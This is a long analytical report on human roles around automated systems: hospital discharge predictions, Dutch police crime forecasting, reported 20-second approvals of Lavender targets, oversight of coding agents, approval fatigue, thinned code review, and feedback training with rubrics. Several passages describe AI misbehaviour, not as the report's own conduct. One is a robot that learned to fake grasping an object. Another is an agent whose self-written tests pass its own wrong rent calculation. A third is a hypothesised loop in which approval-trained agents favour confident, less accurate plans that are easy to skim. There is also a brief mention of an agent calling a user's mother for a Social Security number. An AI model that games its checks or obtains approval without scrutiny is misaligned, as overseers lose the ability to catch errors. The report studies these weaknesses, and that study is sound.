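| She follows the prediction | On target, and the patient goes home in time | On target, and the patient loses a week of necessary care |
| She overrides it | Off target, and the insurer pays for an unnecessary week | Off target, and the patient gets the care |

The employer wants the manager to follow the prediction when it is right and override it when it is wrong. But the target records only whether she followed it, so a correct override counts against her just as much as approving an unnecessary week of care. If she follows a bad prediction, she meets her target and the error is attributed to the program. If she overrides it, she has to answer for the extra days herself, even when she is right. She still has the authority to approve those days, but she now has to be willing to risk her job as well as believe that the patient needs care.

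The coordinator also has less reason to read the therapist's notes. They might show her that a patient can't yet climb the stairs at home, and she would then have to choose between the patient and the target. If she intends to follow the prediction anyway, she can instead spend the time on the useful work of an output translator, arranging a walking frame and explaining the discharge date to the family.

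The target also makes it harder to tell whether the program works well. If staff have to keep actual stays within 1% of predicted ones, comparing the two will make the predictions look almost perfect, however many patients went home too early. The comparison is not an independent test, because the prediction helped to determine the actual stay. If the company adds these stays to its records of earlier patients, the program will also base later predictions on them. Testing the program would require other evidence, such as how many patients fell at home or returned to hospital. When STAT published its first article in March 2023, naviHealth had not published any study of how well nH Predict performed in practice.

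There is a reasonable case for paying attention to how often coordinators agree with the algorithm. For decades, nursing homes made large profits by keeping patients as long as possible, and they sometimes billed Medicare for care nobody needed. If one coordinator's patients always stay a week longer than predicted, her manager should probably ask why. The nursing home might persuade her too easily, or she might have the patients who live alone on the third floor. Her manager can find out which by asking, and can tell the people who maintain the program if it keeps getting such patients wrong. Under the target the former employees described, the coordinator's answer would have made no difference.

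## Analysts who explain a model's outputs to others

The naviHealth coordinators explained a predicted discharge date to patients and families, who could do little about it. Other output translators brief colleagues who can act on a model's results, such as a police chief deciding where to send patrols. These translators can have a lot of influence, because the people they brief may never look at the model.

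One of the most detailed studies of such analysts is Waardenburg's *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* (2021), which describes 31 months of fieldwork with the Dutch police, from October 2016 to April 2019. She spent 565 hours observing "intelligence officers" at a station in a large city, attended their meetings with managers, and did some of their work herself. She later published the study with Huysman and Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

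### A map of next week's burglaries

The Crime Anticipation System (CAS) divided the country into squares 125 metres on each side and estimated the probability of crimes such as burglary and car theft in each square in the near future. Police data scientists trained it on three years of records, using 47 facts about each square. Nineteen described the area's people and homes, such as the average house price, and 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary.

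CAS used logistic regression, a common statistical method. In its basic form, it turns the facts x₁ to x₄₇ into a probability *p*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₇x₄₇))

Training sets the weights, b₀ to b₄₇, so that the probabilities fit the past records as well as possible. If a fact has a positive weight, a higher value raises the predicted probability of a crime. CAS then coloured the squares whose probability passed a threshold, with darker colours for higher probabilities. It also predicted the riskiest four-hour periods of the week, so that managers could decide where and when to send patrols.

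The map did not show why a crime was likely in a particular place. After a trial in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the police academy suggested that intelligence officers could explain this. The officers would also adjust predictions for local changes, such as the arrest of a burglar, and add details such as the methods burglars were using. One data scientist thought they could do this without understanding the model, since "they just get the maps".

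The officers had little preparation for this. Their previous job was looking up information for colleagues, according to *Hotspots and blind spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018), an earlier paper from the same fieldwork. One officer called the old department a "shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses".

### Messenger: copying out the map

At first, the officers passed along every prediction. A week has 42 four-hour periods and CAS covered four types of crime, so an officer selected a period from a menu 168 times and typed any prediction that appeared into a Word document. Doing this well could take a day or two.

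An officer whom Waardenburg calls Eva told a management meeting that she had struggled to interpret the predictions. She had therefore decided to "take CAS at face value" and present the full list. She was strictly an output translator, putting coloured squares into words without judging them.

The managers had hoped that Eva would tell them what was behind the predictions, but she assumed they probably knew. The list was too long for them to use, and one manager said they were quick to ignore predictions that were too broad.

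### Interpreter: looking for reasons

The officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show which facts had produced each prediction. One officer said even the top three would help. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables, but it didn't show which ones mattered in a particular square. They believed the model's reasoning was probably too complex for people to follow.

This may have been partly a problem of organisation, although Waardenburg treats it as a barrier that the officers could not cross. The data scientists worked in a different building and met the officers only about twice a year. Waardenburg herself describes CAS as a relatively simple learning algorithm. In a basic logistic regression, each product bᵢxᵢ is one fact's contribution to the total, and a program can compare these contributions with those in an average square and list the biggest differences.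 Such a list wouldn't show why burglars choose a street, and it can mislead when several facts are closely related. But it could have helped an officer called Fred, who wanted to know whether a prediction came mainly from past crimes or from data about the residents. He would suggest patrols in the first case and warning people to improve their locks in the second.

Without such a tool, the officers searched the police databases for explanations. They wondered, for example, why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. They found that when residents had been out all day, the burglary report gave a range of times, such as 08:00 to 18:00. The officers concluded that CAS counted only the start of the range.

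Ten invented reports, each with that same range, show why this matters. The last column spreads each burglary evenly over the ten hours when it could have happened.

| Period | Burglaries if only the start counts | Burglaries if each is spread over its range |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | 10 | 4 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 0 | 4 |
| 16:00–20:00 | 0 | 2 |

A manager who used the middle column would send all the patrols in the morning, even though most of the burglaries could well have happened later. When the officers suggested a different calculation, the data scientists replied that theirs was the "only scientifically proven method". Another officer objected that CAS was predicting car burglaries in areas where cars weren't allowed, and the lead developer answered that the place really was a parking area.

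By this point, the officers were monitoring the model in Sheridan and Hennessy's sense. They compared its outputs with police reports and found what was probably a fault, but they couldn't get anyone to correct it. They could still change what the managers saw. They cut the usual 28 or so time periods to five and the 56 or so locations to two, and deleted predictions that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions for places with no burglaries the week before. They also added descriptions of the housing and the names of possible suspects, which the managers had asked for.

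They sometimes chose hotspots for reasons other than crime. One day in November 2017, according to Waardenburg and colleagues, an officer called Louisa had to choose between two familiar hotspots and two new ones. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the same places.

The managers found the shorter lists much more useful and gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year, which won the station a national award, and the managers largely credited the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that the fall could have other causes, such as criminals moving into cybercrime. Even if better patrolling caused part of it, the patrols had followed a heavily edited version of the algorithm's predictions.

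### Curator: leaving the model out

The head of the intelligence department eventually suggested that the officers rely on their own expertise. They asked the local IT desk for an Excel-based tool for storing police reports, labelling them and searching them for patterns. It also calculated the likely times of past crimes from the full range of times in each report. It made no predictions, but the officers could see how it reached every result.

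One Sunday, Louisa spent a long time reading and labelling reports of car burglaries until she saw a pattern connecting them. Work like this now produced the recommendations, which the officers presented on a single slide without naming a source. On one slide, they advised the police to test drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights. "We don't refer to CAS anymore," said Wendy, an officer. If the officers looked at CAS at all, they did so after they had identified a problem, to see whether its output matched.

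The managers never noticed this. They checked their phones while the officers explained the figures, then mostly followed the advice. In one email, they announced that they were sending a specialised team to an area "based on the home and car burglary predictions". The head of the intelligence department told his staff not to bother the managers with which tools had produced a recommendation.

### What were the officers overseeing?

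The officers in this case started as clerks and gained expertise and influence. Wendy said her department now had "a seat at the table". Translating helped them because they had to read police reports and question patrol officers before they could explain a prediction. The case therefore doesn't fit a simple story in which automation turns experts into clerks.

As interpreters, they oversaw the model's outputs to some extent, since they compared predictions with other evidence and removed those they thought were wrong. They could still make mistakes, because a week without burglaries doesn't prove next week will be quiet, and predicting such a change is one reason to have a model.

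As curators, the analysts had mostly stopped judging the model's outputs. In the earlier diagram, their own judgement *J* now determined their advice, and the machine's output *M* had almost no effect on it. They were not overseeing CAS, but they had a great deal of control over where the police went, and hardly anyone was overseeing them.

The managers thought much of the officers' judgement came from a model, so they could not check it properly. Patrol officers had the same problem. At a briefing in June 2018, Louisa showed a slide that linked a suspect to a predicted nuisance problem. CAS predicted only places and times, so she had found the man in a police database and added him herself. Several patrol officers objected that he was a much tougher criminal and that it was ridiculous to watch him for nuisance. They stopped objecting after their commander replied that the information came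 from the intelligence department, so there would "surely be a reasonable link".

If Louisa had presented the name as her own guess, the patrol officers might have kept arguing, because they knew the man and she had only read about him. But they had come to see data as more objective than personal knowledge. One of them distrusted neighbourhood officers' recommendations because such an officer is "somehow subjective and has his own agenda". The intelligence officers, who had once chosen hotspots to keep patrols from getting bored, had also come to see data as more objective.

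The officers' own recommendations may well have been better than the model's, but nobody tested this. The station could have saved both sets of predictions each week and later counted how many crimes each had anticipated. The comparison would have been imperfect, since patrols may prevent predicted crimes, but it would have given the data scientists some reason to reconsider how CAS calculated times. Instead, they believed that the officers were adding useful context to its predictions. Like the Ontario caseworkers who chose entries for their effects, the officers worked around a fault in the software, which remained unfixed.

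The police began phasing out CAS on 1 December 2025, according to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, the program's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. The entry describes staff combining CAS results with other police information to recommend where to send people. This work fits the interpreter stage better than the curator stage.

In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het artikel ‘Politie stapte in stilte af van algoritme’* (2026), justice minister van Weel explained the decision to parliament. He wrote that CAS had helped several police teams, but its exact operational value was unclear and it no longer met current standards. The police had concluded that fixing its shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. He added that the results of preventive measures are generally hard to measure. They are even harder to measure if staff have replaced the predictions without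 telling anyone, because a fall in burglaries then can't be used to judge the model.

It isn't clear how many stations this happened at. Waardenburg studied only one closely, but officers at the regional and national intelligence gatherings she attended agreed, towards the end of her fieldwork, that they needed to substitute predictions. The minister assured parliament that CAS never led to police action without additional information and a human judgement, but human judgement played a much larger part at Waardenburg's station than this suggests.

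### Twenty seconds to approve a target

The Dutch officers ended up directing patrols, though they had no formal authority over them. Some Israeli intelligence officers have said that they had the authority to reject a computer's suggestions about whom to kill but made little use of it.

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the sister publications +972 and Local Call on a system known as Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024), which summarised their account for *Fortune*, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People with high scores became potential targets for assassination, and at one point as many as 37,000 people were potential targets.

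The figure of 20 seconds seems to come from one of these officers, who was estimating their own work. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), which reproduces part of the investigation, attributes it to a single source who normally spent about that long on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male. +972's follow-up later that month, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to "intelligence officers" in general. According to Meyer, officers described checks that took only seconds, so the habit may have been common.

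At 20 seconds each, one person could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. The officers also said they knew that Lavender misidentified people in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. These were potential targets, so this isn't an estimate of how many people the army attacked by mistake. Checking that a target is male can catch an error only when the system has marked a woman, so a man confused with someone else always passes.

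An officer who approves targets this way is a rubber stamp rather than a translator. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes one who told *The Guardian* that he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Examining the underlying intelligence might have given him an independent standard, but according to the investigation, the army didn't require officers to do so.

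The officers' account suggests that the software wasn't the only cause of this. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, they said, several people discussed each target and a legal adviser signed off on it. Afterwards, their superiors shouted at them to produce more targets. But the software may have made the work easier to bear. One officer who had lost people in the attack trusted the machine more than a grieving soldier because it "did it coldly". The Dutch patrol officers also trusted a recommendation more when they thought it came from data.

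#### The army's reply

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed much of this in a statement to *The Guardian*, which had also published the officers' accounts. The IDF said it had no AI system for identifying terrorists or estimating how likely someone was to be one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions, and that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

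This contradicts the officers' account of what the software does. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024), which assessed four of the army's digital tools, supports the officers' account, describing Lavender as rating people by their suspected links to armed groups. There may be less disagreement about the scale of target production. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce more targets.

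The two accounts of the human check could both be true, because the army described what its rules require and the officers described what they did. An army can require an independent examination and still leave its analysts too little time for one, just as a benefits office can list review among the duties of a caseworker who spends all day typing.

Meyer noted that *Fortune* could not verify the officers' accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that nobody can fully judge such claims without access to the army's systems. The most useful records would show how long analysts spent on each name, which files they opened, and how many names they rejected.

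### When the model can explain itself

CAS gave the Dutch officers a coloured square without a reason, so they looked for one in the police reports. An intelligence analyst who uses a language model can ask it for a reason, and it will nearly always give one. That reason may sound convincing even if it is wrong or has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. She may then see less need to open the reports.

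Some specialists have noticed that as AI agents prove useful, their operators review outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This finding comes from *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about how to detect AI systems that are operating outside human control. It is based on interviews with 14 experts from fields including cybersecurity and open-source intelligence, which uses publicly available information. The paper concludes that monitoring should cover how people respond to an agent as well as what the agent does. Fourteen interviews can't establish how common these changes are, or how much of an analyst's day now goes into querying a model and reformatting its answers.

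The paper is a small example of analysts dividing work with AI. Its researchers used AI tools to help search the literature, draft and edit text, transcribe interviews and identify themes in them. People conducted the interviews, and the researchers say they made the substantive judgements themselves and reviewed all AI-generated text. The division of work is almost reversed in the benefits office, where the caseworker prepares the material and the program makes the judgement.

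But summarising also involves judgement. Suppose a tool sorts interviews into five themes and leaves out a remark that fits none of them. An analyst who reads only the themes won't know anything is missing, and checking the summary's statements wouldn't help, since they could all be accurate. She would have to read at least some of the transcripts herself.

Checking the statements that a summary does contain is simpler, but it takes time. If a summary makes 40 statements and each source takes three minutes to find and read, checking them all takes two hours. If reading the original documents would have taken three hours, the analyst has saved only one, and a busy manager may question whether the two hours of checking are necessary.

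She could instead check ten statements chosen at random, which takes half an hour. If four of the 40 are wrong, the probability that she misses all four is:

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 0.30

So she has about a 70% chance of finding at least one error, although on average she will find only one of the four. That is a reasonable way to learn whether the model's summaries are reliable. But when a single false statement could send the police to the wrong person's door, she should check the source of every statement the decision depends on, however good the summary looks.

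## AI agents and AI training: writing instructions, approving steps, writing rubrics

An analyst who doubts a model's summary can check it against the transcripts. A programmer using an AI agent has more to check, because the agent also edits files and runs commands. She writes its instructions, approves its steps and reads its results, so she may switch between input work and oversight several times an hour. Other people do related work earlier, when companies train the model behind the agent, by writing the principles and rubrics that determine which answers the training rewards.

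### A session with a coding agent

Suppose the firm that maintains the benefits office's ranking program learns that the program reads monthly rents as weekly ones. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the error, and her session has six steps.

1. *Context file.* The project contains a file of standing instructions that the agent reads first, which explains how the code is organised and what the agent must never delete. Keeping this file up to date is input work.
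2. *Specification.* She describes the fault and says which forms record monthly rents. This is also input work, although she decides here what a correct result would be.
3. *Plan.* The agent proposes to convert monthly rents to weekly ones before the program calculates a score. She reads the plan and tells the agent to leave old records alone. This is checking, but she is checking an intention.
4. *Permission requests.* The agent stops before certain commands and asks whether it may run them. Her answer is a check if she has understood the command.
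5. *Tests.* The agent runs small programs that compare the new code's results with expected ones. Whether this is a check depends on who worked out the expected results.
6. *Review.* She reads the changed lines and accepts them or asks for another attempt. This is checking.

A rent of £650 a month is £150 a week, since 650 × 12 / 52 = 150. Suppose the agent divides by four instead and gets £162.50. The plan was right, but the calculation is wrong, and the agent's own test will still pass if it checks for £162.50. Every converted rent will be about 8% too high, and the programmer will notice only if she reads that line or does the sum herself.

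The interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, conducted with 17 developers in July and August 2025, suggest that many developers wouldn't notice if an agent departed from its plan. Several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did. "I just look at the plan," said one, who didn't care what happened in between. Some read test results instead of code, and most never deliberately watched the agent's reasoning as it worked. One developer had published a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and finding that the code "looked legit".

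Developers had practical reasons for these shortcuts. They had a lot of code to review, and they understood it less well because they hadn't written it. When they asked an agent to fix one fault, it might also change something elsewhere, so they had to review everything again. If a review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs four attempts, the developer spends 80 minutes reading to write a few short messages.

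They also adjusted their effort to the stakes. A developer working on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes he needed only for a demonstration.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, and skipping live monitoring matters less when the agent finishes in a few minutes. Companies now sell agents that work for hours, and a plan that someone approved in the morning may not match what the agent is doing by the afternoon.

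Unlike the caseworker, the programmer can inspect and change everything. She sets the goal and later learns whether the program works, so her instructions can be part of overseeing it. She stops being an overseer only if she stops finding out whether the program works, which can happen even while she is free to read the code.

### Permission to continue

The programmer wants to finish the repair before lunch, and each permission request delays her. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out that an agent's user is pursuing her own goal while also being responsible for stopping the agent from doing harm. To judge a request properly, she has to know what the agent has already done, what it is trying to do next, and what the command could cause. Most requests are routine, so she gradually stops paying attention to what she approves. Mitchell and colleagues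 call this *approval fatigue*.

Approval fatigue resembles automation complacency, except that it leaves a record of approval. When a tired programmer clicks "yes" two hundred times without careful review, the log contains two hundred human approvals, whereas a complacent pilot's failure to check an instrument leaves no record.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Like the 95% of risk scores that Spanish police officers left unchanged, the 97% doesn't prove that anyone has stopped reading, since most of the commands may be harmless. The figure for plans doesn't measure vigilance either, since people may reject a safe plan because they wanted something else. But it does show that users object when they can easily answer the question, and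 it is easier to judge whether a plan is what they meant than whether a command is safe.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

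That decline looks like fatigue, though people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach their fiftieth request. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real programmer. Anthropic published these results to support a product change. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have used an automated check instead of most permission requests.

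Many users had already made a similar change themselves. According to Anthropic, 62% had either bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" when the agent wanted to run a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer. Under the automated check, customers can still write rules about what the agent must never do. A programmer who used to answer requests one at a time can now spend a few minutes writing rules that apply to all of them, which moves her control over the agent from the fourth step of the session to the first.

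### One company's attempt to double its output

The main check on finished code is usually a colleague's review. A programmer submits her work as a *pull request*, a proposal to change the shared code, and the colleague reads it, comments and approves it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this check at a software company that gave its developers unlimited AI tools. In June 2025, the chief technology officer asked staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month, when active developers were submitting an average of 44 pull requests a month, up from 21.

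The number of pull requests across the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and 21% received a written human comment, down from about 39%.

| | Earlier | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
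| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed by no person | 11 | 99 |

People were reviewing more code than before, but the amount that no person reviewed had grown ninefold. Automated reviewers covered much of the difference, commenting on about 19% of pull requests at the start and 84% at the end.

The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but a reviewer with twice the work and the same working day probably read some pull requests less closely.

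The decline affected human-written code too, because reviewers had too much work of every kind. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments.

The company's target gave them little reason to resist this, because it counted merged pull requests and an hour spent reviewing a colleague's code added nothing to the reviewer's total. The target for coordinators at naviHealth reportedly went further and penalized good overrides.

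The share of code changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and they weren't more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But he and his colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service breakdowns, and code that becomes difficult to maintain. For example, a wrong rent conversion could stay in the program for a year before anyone reversed it.

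Other organisations show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. By June 2026, the rate of comments on pull requests had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level where there were signs of AI use, and to 46% where there were none. AI-assisted changes were also typically about eight percentage points less likely to receive human review. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few people who submitted many changes may have caused it.

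Automated reviewers don't necessarily make the work easier for human reviewers. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said AI review improved quality and speed, but those who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. Respondents described fatigue, shallow reviews and skipped reviews.

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another survey of reviewers, most respondents reported more pull requests and a problem with low-effort AI submissions from newcomers. Communication changed most when a submission came without context or its author merely repeated what a tool had produced. Such an author is purely an output translator. When the reviewer asks why a line is there, the author asks the AI and passes on its answer under their own name. The reviewer may be the first person to judge the code, though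 she thinks the author already has.

### How much of Google's 88% is checking?

Google DeepMind's figures suggest that people have a larger role there. According to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, AI made 91.3% of the laboratory's code changes as of September 2026, but only 11.9% of its pull requests were fully autonomous. The other 88.1% needed people to set the direction, correct the AI over several rounds, or rewrite core parts by hand.

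A pull request counted as autonomous if people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, so the figure measures how often they instructed the agent but not whether they judged its work. A programmer could write two clear instructions, read every line of the result, and still have her pull request counted as autonomous. If her colleague sent six messages because the first five were vague, then merged the result unread, his pull request would be among the 88% that didn't count as autonomous.

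Some of the 88% must be checking, because correcting an agent's mistake requires noticing it, and someone who rewrites a core module has presumably found fault with the first version. But setting a direction is planning or input work. To separate checking from this other work, Google would have to sort the messages that describe the task from those that respond to a fault in the output. It would also have to count the programmers who read the code and had no comments.

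Google says that AI generates three quarters of its new code and that developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviews ranged from a detailed list of objections to a click.

### Agents that ask people about the physical world

A coding agent can find most of what it needs in files, but an agent handling a car insurance claim can't see the dent, so it asks the driver to photograph the car from several angles.

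Bhatt's March 2026 essay, *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World*, uses the term "Human API" for the menu of requests that an agent can make to a person. An *application programming interface*, or API, defines the requests that one program can make to another. An agent might ask a person to listen for a dripping tap, check whether a wound is healing, or photograph the water level near a bridge.

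Bhatt worries that such people are "less in the loop and more on call". He argues that a clinician exercises authority when signing off on a treatment plan, but works as a thermometer when an agent merely prompts them to check for a fever. Bainbridge used the word "transducer" for much the same position in a factory.

In this report's terms, these people are input translators, and some know even less than the caseworker, who at least knows that her entries affect a benefit claim. Bhatt mentions an agent that reportedly phoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about ingredients. The employees who answered couldn't judge what the agent would do with the information and hadn't agreed to work for it. In another of his examples, an agent needs its user's Social Security number while the user is in a meeting, so it calls the user's mother, who usually picks up.

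Bhatt also thinks that people become worse at reasoning if they spend their time on small confirmations, but he gives no measurements to support this. He proposes logging every question an agent asks a person and limiting how many it can ask in an hour.

Some people who answer an agent do more than act as sensors. A junior doctor whom an agent sends to look at a patient's legs may notice, without being asked, that the patient is confused. Whether that observation helps depends on whether the request lets the doctor report it and whether the doctor can stop what the agent does next. Bhatt describes a shopping agent that hands over to its user for payment, which he sees as a way to pass on responsibility. It does pass on responsibility, but the user can also see what is in the basket and refuse to pay, which is more than the caseworker can do.

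A small market has grown up around these requests. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* describes a website where people list their skills and hourly rates so that agents can hire them to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events. According to the founder's profile on Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks. That is four cents per user a month, so there were probably far more people offering to work than agents hiring them.

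People who do this work exercise little judgement, which may give them a better claim to the protections of employment. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) argues that the more exactly an algorithm specifies a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee and not an independent contractor. For example, someone who is allowed only to photograph a particular door from a particular angle has little control over the result, which may strengthen her claim.

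### When a tired approval becomes training data

Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which people's answers to an agent can also influence later agents. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and often judge agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users disapprove. If a developer treats an approval as a sign of good work, an approval from someone who has stopped reading counts as much as one from someone who has checked everything.

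Suppose an agent can present its plans in a long version that explains the risks or a short one that sounds confident and is easy to skim. These invented figures show what a tired user might do.

| | Long version | Short version |
|---|---|---|
| Plans that are right | 95% | 90% |
| Plans that a tired user approves | 80% | 97% |

Training on approvals would favour the short version, even though its plans are wrong twice as often. The next agent would then present more plans that are easy to approve without thinking, and its users would have less reason to start reading again. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the training uses approval as a proxy for a correct result.

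In this loop, a programmer who clicks "yes" to get back to work unknowingly helps set a future system's objective, even though she has formed no opinion to translate.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper presents the loop as a risk and doesn't measure it. Passi, one of its three authors, also worked on the interviews with developers, so the two works aren't fully independent. Some users let Anthropic use their sessions for training, but this doesn't show that Anthropic rewards a model for every approved command. A developer could limit the problem by comparing approvals with a separate measure of whether the work was correct, which Mitchell and colleagues consider necessary for any use of approvals.

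### From comparing answers to writing the marking scheme

Training on human feedback began with people looking at outputs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips in which a simulated robot or a game character did something, and asked which was better. A second program, the *reward model*, learned to give each clip a score *r* that fitted these choices:

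P(A is preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the formula gives a probability of about 73% that a person prefers A. Training then made behaviour with high scores more common. People used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would have been hard to define mathematically.

These people judged outputs, so they were closer to overseers than to translators, although their choices could affect only later behaviour. They could also be misled by appearances. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

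Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. Ranking takes a lot of reading, and the model produces new answers as it changes.

Later that year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues used a language model to do part of the reading that people had done. They wrote a list of principles, and the model used these to criticise and revise its own answers. A model then compared pairs of answers according to the principles, and they trained the reward model on its choices. People still compared answers for helpfulness. For harmlessness, the paper states, "The only human oversight is provided through a list of rules or principles".

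Rubrics are a more detailed version of the same idea. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for one particular question, each worth a number of points, and a language model marks each answer against it. For *HealthBench* (2025), Arora, Wei and colleagues had 262 physicians help to write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. They built it to test models. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubric scores to train them. In its simplest form, the score is:

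R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

As in the Spanish police's risk score, each criterion has a weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. But this score determines what the model learns to do.

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she has to tell the benefits office that her rent has gone up. The rubric gives five points for saying that she must, three for explaining how, and two for plain language. One answer meets the first two criteria in stiff official prose and scores 8 out of 10. Another meets all three but wrongly adds that she can wait until next year. It scores 10 because no criterion mentions deadlines, and training makes answers like it more common. The rubric's writer could deduct points for a false deadline, but only after seeing or anticipating this mistake.

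The rubric writer literally formats an optimizer's objective. Sheridan and Hennessy doubted that anyone could write a complete objective function for a real process, and she has to write one for every question. Unlike the caseworker, though, she decides what a good answer is. She oversees the training if she also reads the answers that score well and revises her criteria, much as a research head oversees an agent by setting its rules and reading its logs. But if she writes two hundred rubrics to a template and never sees an answer, she is an input translator, even though her input is a value judgement.

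Gunjal and colleagues had language models write even the rubrics, using reference answers as a guide. When an expert supplies the reference answer, her judgement affects the training only indirectly, and she may never see the criteria that a model derived from her answer.

### Can a good test replace a reader?

Many developers would make a strong case that this is progress, and that writing a good specification, test or rubric is oversight at a higher level.

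People cannot read every answer a model produces in training. If a physician needed 30 seconds to apply each HealthBench criterion, marking one answer to every conversation would take about 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and training can require many answers to each question. Requiring a person to read them all would either stop the training or lead to the kind of approval that Anthropic's testers gave.

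A test also checks every later version of the code. A reviewer who notices the wrong rent conversion corrects it once, but if she writes a test that £650 a month must become £150 a week, the test will catch the same mistake whenever it recurs. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* went further, saying that if people took full responsibility for the tests, and the tests captured everything the designers wanted, nobody would need to look at the code.

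Writing tests may also suit human attention better. People rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, so asking them fewer and larger questions could lead them to use more judgement. At the company that doubled its output, human review became thinner, but developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar conclusion from experiments in which simply combining people and AI often produced worse results than the stronger partner alone. It argues that people should move towards specification, verification and oversight, though this shift is barely visible in labour market data so far.

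Exam boards already work this way. The examiner who writes the marking scheme doesn't read every script, but she is still considered in control of the exam. Senior examiners also re-mark a sample of scripts, and the board changes the scheme when good answers turn out to be losing marks. Margondai and colleagues likewise list verification next to specification. The argument for higher-level oversight is convincing when someone both specifies and verifies the work, and when the tests are independent of what they test. An agent that writes its own code and tests can make the same mistake in each, as with the £162.50.

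HealthBench's automated grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, so a model can apply a criterion much as a doctor would. We can't tell from this whether the criteria cover what matters to a patient.

To estimate how often serious faults get through, experts would have to examine a random sample of the answers or code changes that passed, without seeing the scores. If they examined 300 and found no serious faults, the true rate would probably be below about 1%, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the sample size. For a company that merges 3,000 changes a month, that still allows up to about 30 serious faults a month, which may be acceptable in a photo app but not in a program whose decisions affect whether people can pay their rent.

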